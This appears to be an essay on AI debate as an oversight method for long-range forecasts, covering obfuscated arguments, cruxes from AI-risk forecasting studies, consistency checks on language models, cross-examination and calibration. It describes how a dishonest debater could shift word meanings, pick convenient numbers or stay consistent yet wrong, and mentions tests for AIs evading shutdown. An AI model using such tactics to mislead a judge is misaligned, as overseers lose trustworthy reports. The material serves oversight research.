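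Bob can sometimes rebut a forecast without finding the flaw in the argument for it. Companies almost always have a long and reasonable-sounding case for their drug before they start a Phase III trial, and 45% of programmes at that stage fail anyway. Such cases must often contain mistakes that nobody noticed in time. This gives the judge a reason to distrust a 95% forecast that rests on 200 claims about biology, whatever the claims are. The argument is good against rentosertib's most confident supporters because there are many past drugs to count, but it would be much weaker against a forecast about the first attempt at something.

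Long arguments also cause problems when they contain no definite mistake. Debate update partly writes out one honest argument with around thirty claims. On the basic claim the debaters disagreed about most, one was roughly 100% confident and the other 96%. To side with the honest debater on such claims, the judge often had to be at least 99% confident, which the post considers probably unreasonable to ask.

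The same happens to Alice and Bob if they spread their disagreement evenly over twenty steps that must all go well. To reach 70%, Alice has to give each step about 98.2%, and to reach 40%, Bob has to give each about 95.5%. A judge who can't tell 98% from 96% on a single step can't use that step to choose between 70% and 40% for the whole. Decomposition has made each question simpler, but it has also made the judge's small errors matter more. An argument is stable if small errors in its sub-claims rarely change the conclusion, and this one isn't. (Prover-estimator debate, a later protocol in which one debater puts probabilities on the other's sub-claims, tries to deal with obfuscated arguments that are stable.)

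### Do forecasts improve when models break them up?

A debater may also forecast less accurately when it has to reason about a question piece by piece. Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities*, gave four language models from 2024 the same 100 yes-or-no questions, which all resolved in December 2024, after the models' training data ended. They asked each model for a probability with a plain prompt and with 37 variations on it, some of which came from research on human forecasters.

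Prompting the models to break questions up did not improve their forecasts. Compared with the plain request, a prompt to decompose the event raised the average Brier score (higher is worse) by 0.007, and a prompt to build the answer from rough component estimates raised it by 0.008. Both changes were small enough to be chance. A prompt to reason in the Bayesian way, starting from an initial probability and revising it for each piece of evidence, clearly made the forecasts worse. It raised the score by 0.030, when the models' averages were between 0.208 and 0.227. It also made the models more confident, moving their forecasts' average distance from 50% from about 13 percentage points to 20.

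In a second study, which added OpenAI's reasoning models o1 and o1-mini, Schoenegger and colleagues tested a procedure written by superforecasters, people with an exceptional record in forecasting tournaments. The model names two or three related statements, works out how the odds would change if each were true, and then gives a final probability. This raised the Brier score by 0.023, so a method that good human forecasters recommend can evidently make a model's forecasts less accurate. Prompts that started from a base rate did slightly better than the plain request, but only in the simpler of the two statistical analyses.

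These models are now old, and they could not look anything up. Murphy (2026), in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, tested a newer system that searches the web, keeps a written summary of the evidence for and against, and revises its probability as it goes. On 80 questions, Murphy compared the system's own judgment with a procedure that added up the same evidence piece by piece. A language model rated from 0 to 10 how typical each batch of search results would be if the event were going to happen, and how typical it would be if the event were not. The ratio of the two ratings determined how far the odds moved.

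The piece-by-piece procedure was less accurate than the system's overall judgment. Murphy reports accuracy on the Brier Index, where 100 is perfect and saying 50% every time scores 50. The overall judgment scored 70.4, and the best of eight versions of the procedure scored 65.7. Starting probabilities with no search results scored 63.1, so adding up the evidence captured only about a third of the improvement. The procedure did worse even though Murphy chose how strongly to count the evidence by seeing what worked best on these same questions. The best version gave each batch about a third of its full weight. One likely reason is that search results overlap, so five articles repeating one poll look like five pieces of evidence. Kovařík and Carey avoid this problem in their model by assuming that the pieces are independent, which a judge in a real debate could not do.

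Neither study involved an opponent or a judge. A debate breaks a forecast into parts so that someone else can check it, which may be worth some loss of accuracy. But the results suggest that a debater may make its best forecast by weighing everything at once, and may be unable to reach the same number from the parts. *Debate update* similarly says that human experts are justified in being 90% confident far more often than they could write out an argument a layperson could verify.

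One of Murphy's examples shows how much a forecast can depend on how the evidence is weighed. The question was whether the website WorldAtlas would display the name "Gulf of America" before July 2025. In one of five attempts, the system stayed at 65% through several inconclusive searches, during which it found that the site used fixed map images. As it submitted its answer, it dropped to 28%, reasoning that such sites take years to update. It had no new facts and had only given more weight to those it already had. The other four attempts missed the problem with the maps, and the average forecast was 57%. The site did not make the change before the deadline.

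## Near-term questions that bear on a distant forecast

When Alice and Bob agree on the present facts but weigh them differently, they can look for a crux, which is a question that will resolve soon and whose answer would change a debater's probability for the distant claim. In the debate about rentosertib, the result of the Phase III trial is a good crux. Alice gives approval a 70% chance and Bob gives it 40%. If the trial succeeds, their probabilities will rise to 87.5% and 80%, and if it fails, both will fall to about zero. Nearly all of their disagreement is therefore about whether the trial will succeed.

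People debating a forecast that resolves in 2100 need a crux that resolves decades earlier. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Issue Decomposition* describes an early version of this idea. Peter Scoblic and the psychologist Philip Tetlock proposed clusters of short-range questions whose answers would indicate which of several imagined futures was emerging.

### Measuring what a crux is worth

Suppose Alice gives a 10% chance that some disaster happens by 2100, and Bob gives 1%. They find a crux that resolves by 2030.

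| | Alice | Bob | Gap (percentage points) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disaster, as of today | 10% | 1% | 9 | 10 |
| The crux comes true | 20% | 10% | | |
| Disaster, if the crux comes true | 30% | 5% | 25 | 6 |
| Disaster, if it does not | 5% | 0.6% | 4.4 | 9 |

The last row follows from the others. Alice's 10% has to be the average of her two later forecasts, weighted by how likely each is: 0.2 × 30% + 0.8 × 5% = 10%. The same calculation for Bob gives about 0.56%.

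A yes would raise Alice's forecast by 20 points and a no would lower it by 5. These changes cancel out when weighted by their probabilities, as they must for any consistent forecaster. Someone who expects, on average, to be more worried in 2030 should be more worried now. We can therefore measure how useful a crux is by the expected size of the change, whatever its direction. This is 0.2 × 20 + 0.8 × 5 = 8 points for Alice and 0.8 points for Bob.

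Percentage points make Bob look almost immovable, although a yes would multiply his forecast by five. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues (2024), in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, therefore use a logarithmic measure. They take the expected improvement in the forecaster's log score, a proper scoring rule based on the logarithm of the probability given to whatever happened. If p is the forecast today, c the chance of a yes, and y and n the forecasts after a yes and a no, the value of the crux is

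c × D(y, p) + (1 − c) × D(n, p),

where D(q, p) = q log(q/p) + (1 − q) log((1 − q)/(1 − p)). They then divide this by the value of a perfect crux, which would reveal whether the disaster happens. Alice's crux is worth 14% of a perfect one to her, and 9% to Bob.

If the crux comes true, the gap between the debaters' forecasts widens from 9 points to 25, while their ratio narrows from 10 to 6. An overseer who spends money on prevention in proportion to the risk would therefore find the debaters further apart than before, but a judge who wants to know whether they interpret the evidence similarly would find them closer, since both raised their forecasts sharply.

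Whether the crux should bring their forecasts together on average depends on whose probability for it one uses. Using Alice's 20%, the expected gap in 2030 is 8.6 points, because she expects Bob's forecast to rise to 1.4% on average. Using Bob's 10%, it is 6.5 points, because he expects hers to fall to 7.5%. Each expects only the other's forecast to change on average. Rosenberg and colleagues use the geometric mean of the two odds, which here gives a 14% chance for the crux and an expected gap of 7.4 points.

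### The persuasion tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. Roughly half of the 169 participants were superforecasters and half were experts on particular threats. They forecast short-, medium- and long-run dangers from AI, nuclear war, pathogens and other causes (Karger 2023, *Forecasting existential risks*). According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the organisers designed its four stages to reward both accurate forecasts and written reasons that made other people's forecasts more accurate. Participants therefore had a motive to share their best arguments.

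The two groups disagreed most about AI. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. For a catastrophe short of extinction, the figures were 12% and 2.13%. Yet the groups often agreed about AI in the short term. For example, experts expected an AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2030, and superforecasters in 2035. This already suggested that disagreements about the near term might not explain the disagreement about 2100.

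Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that after four months of discussion, neither side had materially changed the other's views. Critics thought this was not a fair test of whether argument could change minds, because participants had divided their time among many subjects, discussion within teams had tailed off, and few of the experts could make the full case for AI risk.

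### Eight weeks on a single question

In April and May 2023 the institute responded with an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to work out what evidence would change their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues recruited 11 sceptics (nine superforecasters and two domain experts from the tournament) and 11 people worried about AI, most of them recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on it, and the median worried participant spent 31. Participants argued on a forum and held one-to-one video calls every two weeks, in which each had to summarise the other's view.

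The question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The worried group's median forecast fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Little of this small convergence came from the discussion. Six worried participants lowered their forecasts, and three of them said they did so because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously after the release of GPT-4.

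One sceptic, who had started at 0.000001%, raised the forecast tenfold after considering how cruxes might change it. The participant saw about a 50% chance that the next seven years would bring a reason to change the forecast, and thought the change would almost certainly be upwards, which meant the forecast was already too low.

The group came up with about 250 ideas for cruxes. Rosenberg and colleagues turned the most promising into 33 questions to forecast in ten minutes each and four to forecast in about an hour each. For each question, participants estimated the probability of a yes and the probability of catastrophe given a yes. The researchers calculated the probability of catastrophe given a no. The table gives the median answers to six of the questions, all of which resolve by 2030. The medians in a row may come from different people, so they need not average out exactly.

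| Question | Chance of yes: worried / sceptics | Worried group's forecast after yes / no | Sceptics' forecast after yes / no |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators find that AI can copy itself, gain resources and evade shutdown | 25% / 1% | 25% / 22.8% | 1% / 0.1% |
| Three of five named safety researchers halve their risk estimates | 20% / 3% | 6% / 32.4% | 0.1% / 0.1% |
| The median superforecaster puts the risk at 5% or more | 30% / 5% | 28% / 16.7% | 1% / 0.02% |
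| Two major powers are at war for a year or more | 11.5% / 2% | 40% / 18.9% | 0.2% / 0.12% |
| AI solves one of a list of famous mathematical problems | 10% / 20% | 20% / 23.8% | 0.12% / 0.1% |
| The US economy grows by at least 4% a year | 25% / 10% | 25% / 25% | 0.1% / 0.1% |

The question about copying and shutdown, which refers to tests by METR or a similar organisation, did most to bring the two sides together. It was the best crux for 49 of the 121 possible pairs of a sceptic and a worried participant. In the middle-ranked pair, a sceptic with the alias Blake put the probability of catastrophe at 0.2%, and a worried participant called Yael put it at 22.9%. A yes would move Blake to 0.22% and Yael to 30.5%, widening the gap, while a no would move them to 0.196% and 19.4%. Since both think a no is more likely, the crux should narrow the gap by about one percentage point. On the logarithmic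 measure, it removes 5.35% of their disagreement. Nearly all of that comes from Yael becoming less worried after a no.

Resolving the same question would reduce disagreement much more for some pairs. It would remove 23% of the disagreement between a sceptic whose forecast was 1.1% and a worried participant whose forecast was 30%. For a few pairs, it would increase the disagreement.

Each group's most informative question was whether people it already trusted would change their minds. The worried group's forecast would fall to 6% if the safety researchers became less worried, but the median sceptic's forecast would not change. One sceptic wrote that the researchers "seem to think very differently to me", and saw no reason to follow them later if they were unconvincing now. Both groups expect that the researchers will not become less worried. That outcome would probably drive the groups further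 apart, because it would raise the worried group's forecasts and leave the sceptics' unchanged.

### Conditional trees

A crux that removes 5% of a disagreement may still be useful if there are many others like it and they don't overlap much. If evaluators had already found that AI could evade shutdown, learning that an AI had also written and released an improved version of itself might do little more to narrow the disagreement. Rosenberg and colleagues did not ask participants what they would believe if several cruxes came true together.

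In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) had experts arrange informative questions into simplified Bayesian networks, diagrams in which the probability of each event depends on earlier ones. A tree for Alice's forecast could begin with her crux for 2030. If the answer is yes, her forecast is 30%, and she looks for the next question that would change it most. That question might be whether developers will have a reliable way to shut such systems down by 2035. She gives that an even chance, and forecasts 10% if they do and 50% if they don't, which averages to 30%. If the answer in 2030 is no, shutdown methods matter less to her, so a different question goes on that branch.

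The study ran from May 2022 to October 2023 with 21 AI experts and a group of skilled generalist forecasters, according to *Conditional Trees* (2024), a page on the public forecasting site Metaculus. The distant question was whether AI would reduce the human population below 5,000 before 2100. Metaculus opened this question to the public, along with the four nearer-term questions that the study found most informative. For each of the four, visitors can forecast the distant event once assuming the answer is yes and once assuming it is no.

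In a debate, a tree would let the judge see where two forecasts differ. *Conditional forecasting as model parameterization*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests using another person's tree structure with your own probabilities. If Bob does this with Alice's tree, he may agree with her about 2030 and disagree only about shutdown methods, so the debate can focus on those. He may also object that she has left out the questions that matter. The tree doesn't settle that objection, but a written list of questions is easier to criticise than an overall impression.

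### Why the forecasts moved so little

One explanation is that argument failed because the two sides never properly understood each other. Rosenberg and colleagues tested this by asking participants for the best arguments on each side, and each side's summary of the other's arguments largely matched the arguments the other side gave. They call this moderate evidence against the explanation in one part of their report and strong evidence in another. Moderate seems right, because listing an opponent's arguments is a fairly weak test of understanding, and the researchers had chosen people who disagreed strongly to begin with.

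Scientists who run experiments with their rivals seem to change their minds more often than the forecasters did. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, participants reported a change of belief in about 34% of their answers, reported no change in 24%, and said it was complicated in 41%. These figures are self-reported. The collaborations also produced new data, whereas the forecasters had only each other's arguments and the news.

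Another possibility is that the cruxes were weak. Each forecaster spent only ten minutes on most of them, and the answers were unstable. One question asked whether there would be two AI-caused disasters by 2030, the second larger than the first. After ten minutes' thought, the worried group's median forecast if the answer was yes was 37%. When they spent an hour on the same question, it was 17%, so an event that had raised their forecast now lowered it. Individual answers after the hour ranged from 6% to 90%. Participants also predicted their own reactions badly. The worried group mostly expected new AI policies to have little effect on their forecasts, but several then lowered them because of political attention to AI.

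Better questions could therefore exist, but the table suggests a limit on how much they could help. The two groups disagreed widely about whether evaluators would find the dangerous abilities (25% against 1%). If that had been the source of their disagreement about 2100, learning the answer would have brought their forecasts together, but the medians stay more than 20 points apart after either answer. So the groups disagree about both the crux and the inference step from it, whereas Alice and Bob disagree only about the crux in the rentosertib example.

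The clearest example is a question about how participants' forecasts would change if the world economy grew by more than 15% in a single year before 2070. Ten said such growth would make catastrophe more likely, eight said less likely, and four said it would make no difference. Some saw it as a sign of AI powerful enough to be dangerous, and others as a sign that people had learned to control AI. Both groups were split, so even people with similar forecasts would disagree about what such growth meant.

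That leaves differences in priors, the probabilities people start from before they consider the evidence. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* cites Robert Aumann's theorem that rational people cannot disagree if they have identical priors, know each other's current probabilities and know that everyone knows them. The theorem doesn't apply to people whose priors differ. The sceptics tended to start from the view that the world usually changes slowly and that extinction would require many things to go wrong, while the worried group started from the many species that died out after humans arrived, and thought that survival would require many things to go right. No event before 2030 is likely to show which starting point is better.

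The two groups disagree partly about timing. The worried group gave a 40% chance of a severe outcome from AI (extinction, the loss of half the population or very low well-being) within the next thousand years, and the sceptics gave 30%. But for the period before 2100, their estimates were 35% and 7.6%. The median worried participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the median sceptic by 2450. A decade with little sign of this change would be mild evidence against the worried group's date and almost no evidence against the sceptics' date.

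Different priors, including different habits of interpreting evidence, seem the best of the three explanations. This explanation is incomplete, since the cruxes were rough and nobody has tested them in combination. With only 22 participants, it is also hard to say how common such a disagreement is.

### Surprising answers and short-range results

Most of the adversarial collaboration's questions resolve in 2030, and a surprising answer may not change anyone's forecast. The mathematical question in the table was whether AI would be responsible for solving the Collatz conjecture or one of the remaining Hilbert or Millennium Prize problems.

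The worried group gave this a 10% chance and the sceptics 20%, so a yes would surprise most of them. It is still a poor crux, because by their own forecasts a yes should barely affect their views on catastrophe. The sceptics' median forecast of catastrophe after a yes was 0.12%, and the worried group's was 20%, slightly lower than after a no.

*Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored forecasts from the earlier tournament on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025 and found the superforecasters and the experts about equally accurate overall.

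### Using a crux before a judge

None of these experiments had a judge. Each participant had to persuade someone already committed to the opposite view, whereas a debater has to persuade a third party, who may be easier to convince. A crux can also help a judge without changing either debater's mind. If the crux resolves within weeks, developers can calculate each debater's Brier score on it and use the result in training.

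That would reward accuracy about the crux, but not about what the crux implies for the distant forecast. Alice's claim that a yes would make the disaster 30% likely stays unresolved until 2100. If she says 15% instead, no observation in 2030 can show which figure was better. A debater could become very good at forecasting cruxes that have little bearing on the distant claims in dispute.

Bob can immediately check whether Alice's forecasts are consistent. Suppose she keeps her forecast of 10% but warns that the disaster will become far more likely once AI companies release more powerful models, which she considers 99% certain. Her forecast after that release can be at most 10% ÷ 0.99, or about 10.1%, because otherwise her overall forecast today would exceed 10%. Either the release should barely raise her forecast, or her current forecast is too low. Bob can show this to the judge without knowing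 what will happen by 2100.

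## Contradictions between a debater's forecasts

Bob needed no evidence about AI companies to object to Alice's 10% and 99%. Her claims about the disaster together broke a rule of probability, so she had to give up at least one of them. An opponent can look for contradictions like this in any set of related forecasts, even forecasts about the distant future.

### Sure losses

Suppose Alice gives each of two rival parties a 60% chance of winning an election. If she is willing to bet at those odds, she will pay 0.60 for a ticket that returns 1.00 if the first party wins, and another 0.60 for the same kind of ticket on the second. The tickets cost her 1.20 in total and at most one can pay out, so she loses 0.20 if either party wins and all 1.20 if a third party does.

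Arbitrage is profiting from mismatched prices, and a Dutch book is a set of bets that guarantees one side a loss. Bruno de Finetti proved that a set of forecasts allows a Dutch book exactly when no probability distribution fits all of them, as Andrews and Sarkar (2026) recall in *Dutch Books for Language Models*. Forecasts that don't allow a Dutch book are called coherent, or consistent.

Alice may reply that she never offered to bet, but the same inconsistency affects her Brier score. If one of the two parties wins, her forecasts score 0.4² + 0.6² = 0.52 in total, while forecasts of 50% for each would score 0.50. If a third party wins, the totals are 0.72 and 0.50. Bob can therefore name a pair of forecasts that beats hers whatever happens, which he could never do against a single forecast of 60%. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (Dragonevskiy, 2026) gives the general result that replacing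 inconsistent forecasts with the nearest consistent set lowers their total Brier score in every possible outcome.

Conditional forecasts allow a further check. For any events A and B,

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B | A).

In the debate about rentosertib, Alice gave the trial an 80% chance of success and gave approval by 2030 an 87.5% chance if it succeeded. She must therefore give a 70% chance that both happen. Suppose she says 50% at another point in the debate. Bob can then make three bets with her:

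- He buys a ticket for 0.50 that pays 1.00 if the trial succeeds and approval follows by 2030.
- He sells her a ticket for 0.70 that pays 0.875 if the trial succeeds.
- He sells her a ticket for 0.875 that pays 1.00 if approval follows by 2030, and refunds her if the trial fails.

If the trial fails, Bob returns the 0.875 and keeps 0.70 − 0.50 = 0.20. If it succeeds, he owes her 0.875, the price she paid for the refundable ticket. If approval then follows, he owes her another 1.00, but his own ticket pays him 1.00. He ends up 0.20 ahead in every case.

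A contradiction between two forecasts doesn't show which one is wrong. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a candidate with a forecast 40% chance of winning by at least one point and a 50% chance of winning by at least five. These can't both be right, since every five-point win is also a one-point win. The smallest correction is to make both 45%. If the true chances are 50% and 40%, this improves both forecasts. If they are 40% and 30%, it makes the first forecast worse, because 40% was already right. When Bob catches Alice in a contradiction, she can therefore keep the number she cares about and change the other one. The contradiction hurts her more if her case depends on both.

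### Testing language models for contradictions

Paleka and colleagues automated this kind of search. They began with 242 questions from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold and 1,000 that a language model had written from news articles. All resolved between May and August 2024. A model then built sets of logically related questions, such as P, Q and "P and Q". The researchers kept the combinations that a model rated most relevant, to avoid joining unrelated subjects such as SpaceX's value and Sri Lanka's rice production. Another model call rejected sets that lacked the intended logical relation. The forecasting models answered each question separately, and the researchers tested the answers against ten rules of probability.

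To compare violations of different rules, Paleka and colleagues measured the profit a trader could guarantee. At fixed prices the trader could repeat the winning bets forever, so they imagined a market in which prices move as the trader buys. Moving an event's price from the forecast f to a new price p earns log p − log f if the event happens, and log(1 − p) − log(1 − f) if it doesn't. The measure is the largest total profit that the trader can be sure of. For an event with forecast a and its opposite with forecast b, it is

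−2 log(√(a(1 − b)) + √((1 − a)b)).

This measure is zero when a and b add up to 1. Forecasts of 50% and 60% give about 0.01, which the researchers chose as the threshold for failing a check. Alice's two forecasts of 60% give 0.04. Forecasts of 89% and 1% give 0.057, even though their sum is only ten points below 100%, because the measure is stricter near 0 and 1.

The researchers then compared each model's violations with its Brier score on the original questions. A positive correlation in the table means that less consistent models tended to forecast less accurately.

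| Rule | Questions from forecasting sites | Questions from news articles |
|---|---|---|
| P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A) | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| The same rule for three events | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| "A and B" lies within the limits set by A and B | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| An event and its opposite add up to 100% | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| The law of total probability | 0.20 | −0.11 |
| All ten rules together | 0.62 | 0.49 |

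The conditional rule was the best guide to accuracy. The law of total probability, which Bob used against Alice's forecast of disaster, was a poor guide. It still proves that she contradicted herself, but the judge can learn little from that contradiction about how good a forecaster she is.

Even the high correlations call for some caution because they come from at most 15 combinations of model and prompt. Paleka and colleagues also note that better models tend to be both more consistent and more accurate. Error rates on MMLU, a general-knowledge exam that doesn't test forecasting, had correlations of 0.55 and 0.38 with the same Brier scores, and the correlations for the ten rules together were only slightly higher.

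The researchers also released 3,000 checks built from 900 questions that resolve by or in 2028. One question is whether Switzerland will hold a referendum on joining the European Union before 1 January 2028. The checks can be scored without waiting for the questions to resolve. GPT-4o, reasoning step by step, failed 66% of the checks on the conditional rule and 49% of those on an event and its opposite. It failed only 7% of the checks that an event is no more likely than something it implies.

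### Do newer models still contradict themselves?

Newer models still often give contradictory forecasts. Yuan and colleagues tested GPT-5.1, with web search, on questions released between May and July 2026. They asked it separately for the probability of an event and of its opposite, which should add up to 100%. The squared gap between the sum and 100% averaged 0.047, which corresponds to a gap of about 22 percentage points.

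Andrews and Sarkar asked 15 models, including Claude Opus 5 and versions of GPT-5.6, 14 related questions about a stock's next-day return. They repeated this for 100 combinations of stock and date, and calculated the largest profit per unit staked that a trader could guarantee by betting at the model's probabilities. One model, for example, once gave 40% and 38.3% to two neighbouring ranges of returns but 81.7% to the two combined. The average guaranteed profit ranged from 0.002 for GPT-OSS-120B to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. Brier scores varied much less, from 0.197 to 0.216, but the two measures ranked the models very similarly, with a correlation of 0.91. Some of the models may have seen the outcomes in training, which would affect their Brier scores.

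The same test works on outcomes that are years away. For a single day's return two, five or ten years ahead, the guaranteed profit was between 0.007 and 0.008, about four times the profit for the next day's return. The profit did not grow steadily as the forecasts reached further ahead.

Irrelevant remarks in the prompt could raise the profit about tenfold, and one of the worst was a user's comment that "my gut says the probability is around 70%". But when Andrews and Sarkar put all 14 questions to GPT-OSS-120B in a single prompt, the contradictions almost disappeared. A debater that sees all of Bob's questions together can probably make its forecasts consistent too, so Bob would learn more by asking them separately.

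### Cross-examination

Elizabeth Barnes, Paul Christiano and their colleagues at OpenAI devised a way to do this after trial debates in which dishonest debaters kept changing what their words meant. Suppose Alice says that there are five prime numbers up to 10, when there are four. She argues that there are three primes between 0 and 5, and two between 5 and 10. If Bob disputes the first count, she lists 2, 3 and 5. If he disputes the second, she lists 5 and 7. Each count is right on some reading of "between", but she has counted 5 twice.

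In cross-examination, Bob questions copies of Alice taken from an earlier point in the debate. The copies cannot communicate and don't know which claim he will dispute. He asks whether "between 5 and 10" includes 5. If they keep saying no, her count of two is false. If they keep saying yes, he can attack the step of adding the two counts. If their answers conflict, he quotes them to the judge. The questioning happens outside the main debate, so it takes up the judge's time only when Bob quotes an answer.

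In the formal theory, cross-examination extends the problems debate can solve from the class PSPACE to the class NEXP, where the full argument can be far too long for the judge to read. The debater has to commit to the whole argument in advance, because any copy of the debater may be questioned about any part of it.

Bob could ask one copy of Alice how likely the trial is to succeed, another how likely approval is if the trial succeeds, and a third how likely both are. Alice then can't choose whichever number suits each stage of the argument. If she refuses to give one of the numbers and later relies on that number, Bob can quote her refusal.

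An honest debater will also contradict itself. Paleka and colleagues point out that moving between 48% and 50% on an election from one run to the next is no reason to dismiss a forecaster. But Bob can keep asking questions until he finds a worse contradiction. Andrews and Sarkar's measure never falls as questions are added, so a long enough interrogation could make almost any model look careless. The judge would need to know how many questions Bob asked, and should probably ignore gaps that are normal for the model. Putting the same questions to copies of Bob would also help.

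### Consistent but wrong

Suppose Alice now gives the incumbent a 99% chance of winning and a 1% chance of losing. These add up to 100%, and no set of bets guarantees a profit against her. If the evidence supports 70% and 30%, both of her numbers are wrong by 29 points. Bob could say 1% and 99% and be just as consistent. Andrews and Sarkar give the more extreme example of a forecaster who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150% and who never contradicts itself. To expose this kind of error, Bob needs evidence about the event or about how often Alice's past 99% forecasts came true. Consistency checks are most useful against a debater who improvises and much less useful against one who has worked out a complete but mistaken view.

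### Does training for consistency improve accuracy?

Developers could reward a model for avoiding contradictions before any outcome is known. Paleka and colleagues tried a simpler method that involved no training. Their program asked GPT-4o-mini related questions, then replaced its forecasts with the prices a trader would choose to profit from the contradictions between them. The forecasts became more consistent on the rules the program used, but they did not reliably become more accurate or more consistent on other rules.

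Yuan and colleagues trained a small model, with a penalty for inconsistency, to revise GPT-5.1's forecasts on related questions after reading the forecasts and the reasons for each. The revised forecasts had a 9.3% lower Brier score and 82–90% less inconsistency. When the researchers removed the penalty, the Brier score improved by about the same amount, 9.7%, but far more contradictions remained. When they removed the written reasons instead, the improvement shrank to 2.7%. The penalty therefore made the forecasts more consistent, while most of the gain in accuracy depended on the reasons. Telling GPT-5.1 to make its numbers consistent removed every contradiction but made the Brier score 4% worse. This suggests that a judge who finds a contradiction should look at the arguments behind both numbers before deciding which to distrust.

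Dragonevskiy's experiments show that training a model to be consistent can make it less accurate. He trained a small language model to answer factual questions and penalised it by the profit a trader could guarantee against its answers. On new statements and their negations, the median profit fell from 0.237 to 0.003. But in two of the four runs, the model became more consistent while its accuracy on simple chains of reasoning fell to chance. A model could be consistent without being accurate by giving every statement a probability of 50%, or by giving confident answers that agreed with one another but not with the facts.

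Adding a Brier score on statements with known answers mostly fixed this. Eight of ten runs met Dragonevskiy's standard for stability, and accuracy on new facts averaged 84.8%, compared with 83.2% for models trained without the trader. In another experiment, a small network trained to play the trader learned to put about 75% of its budget on real contradictions instead of decoys, up from about 50% at the start, so an opponent can learn to find contradictions for itself. The method was less reliable at a larger scale, where one of four runs still collapsed.

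Training a model to forecast can also make its forecasts more consistent. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning reduced a small forecasting model's arbitrage violations by 15% on the long-range checks from Paleka and colleagues, although its forecasts for an event and its opposite became less consistent with each other.

On this evidence, rewarding consistency alone is likely to lead at least some models to make forecasts that are consistent with each other but wrong. Adding questions with known answers helps, but for distant forecasts those questions would have to resolve much earlier than the event itself. As with her crux for 2030, Alice could score well on them and still choose what they imply for the distant event, as long as her forecasts are consistent.

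## Calibration and what a track record shows

Even if Alice's forecasts are consistent and Bob can't fault her facts, he can ask how often she has been right before. Alice may welcome the question and answer with an argument of her own:

1. On forecasts that have resolved, events she called 90% likely happened about 90% of the time, and her other probabilities were equally reliable.
2. The new claim is of the same kind.
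3. She is forecasting as honestly now as she did then.
4. So the judge should trust the probability she gives now.

The judge can accept this without following Alice's reasoning. A good record would give the judge reason to trust the inference step that the debaters could not settle in the rentosertib case, and the unexplained rules of thumb that Barnes thought debate handles badly. People trust weather forecasts for much the same reason. But each premise needs more evidence than a judge is likely to have.

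### How long a record has to be

Suppose Alice always says 90%, but the events happen only 85% of the time. Over 20 forecasts, a calibrated forecaster who always says 90% would be right 18 times on average, and Alice would be right 17 times. But Alice would still be right at least 18 times in about 40% of such runs, so a score of 18 gives the judge very little evidence that she is calibrated.

Bob needs a test that wrongly accuses a true 90% forecaster no more than 5% of the time and catches an 85% forecaster 80% of the time. The usual formula for the number of forecasts is

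n = [1.645 × √(0.9 × 0.1) + 0.842 × √(0.85 × 0.15)]² ÷ (0.90 − 0.85)² ≈ 252,

where 1.645 and 0.842 are the points on the normal curve that correspond to 5% and 80%. Bob would then accuse Alice if fewer than about 219 of the 252 events happened. This covers only her 90% forecasts. By the same formula, telling 70% from 65% takes about 530 forecasts, and telling 1% from 2% takes roughly 800.

Gross overconfidence is much easier to expose. Suppose Alice has made fifty forecasts at 99% and five of the events failed to happen. If her forecasts were well calibrated, the chance of a record that bad would be less than one in 5,000, so Bob can cite it to discredit her next 99% forecast. A short record can therefore be strong evidence against extreme confidence, but it takes hundreds of cases to support a moderate forecast.

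These figures assume that the outcomes are independent, and often they aren't. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of political questions that all depend on who wins an election. Suppose there are a hundred such questions, and two parties are equally likely to win. An honest forecaster answers 50% each time and scores 0.25. A gambler who answers as if one party were certain to win has a 50% chance of a perfect score. If many models compete, a lucky gambler will probably come first, even though its hundred correct answers all depend on one correct guess. The winner of a 2022 forecasting contest admitted to choosing answers to maximise the chance of winning instead of the accuracy of each answer.

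### Telling likely events from unlikely ones

A forecaster who always gives the base rate is calibrated but can't tell one case from another. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026), in *Foresight Arena*, separate the two abilities with a formula that the meteorologist Allan Murphy published in 1973:

Brier score = uncertainty + calibration error − discrimination.

To apply it, group the forecasts by stated probability. If a share o of all the events happened, uncertainty is o(1 − o), which doesn't depend on the forecaster. Calibration error is the average squared gap between each group's stated probability and the frequency with which its events happened. Discrimination is the average squared gap between each group's frequency and o. (Statisticians call it "resolution".)

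Paleka and colleagues illustrate the difference with a conclave of 100 cardinals, one of whom will become pope. One forecaster gives every cardinal a 1% chance. Another gives 10% to each of five favourites, including the eventual pope, and 0.5% to each of the rest.

| | Uncertainty | Calibration error | Discrimination | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% for everyone | 0.0099 | 0 | 0 | 0.0099 |
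| 10% for five favourites, 0.5% for the rest | 0.0099 | 0.0005 | 0.0019 | 0.0085 |

The forecaster who picked out favourites is less well calibrated, because one in five of them became pope instead of the forecast one in ten. But that forecaster has the better Brier score and is more useful. So when Alice says she is calibrated, Bob should ask whether she did better than the base rate.

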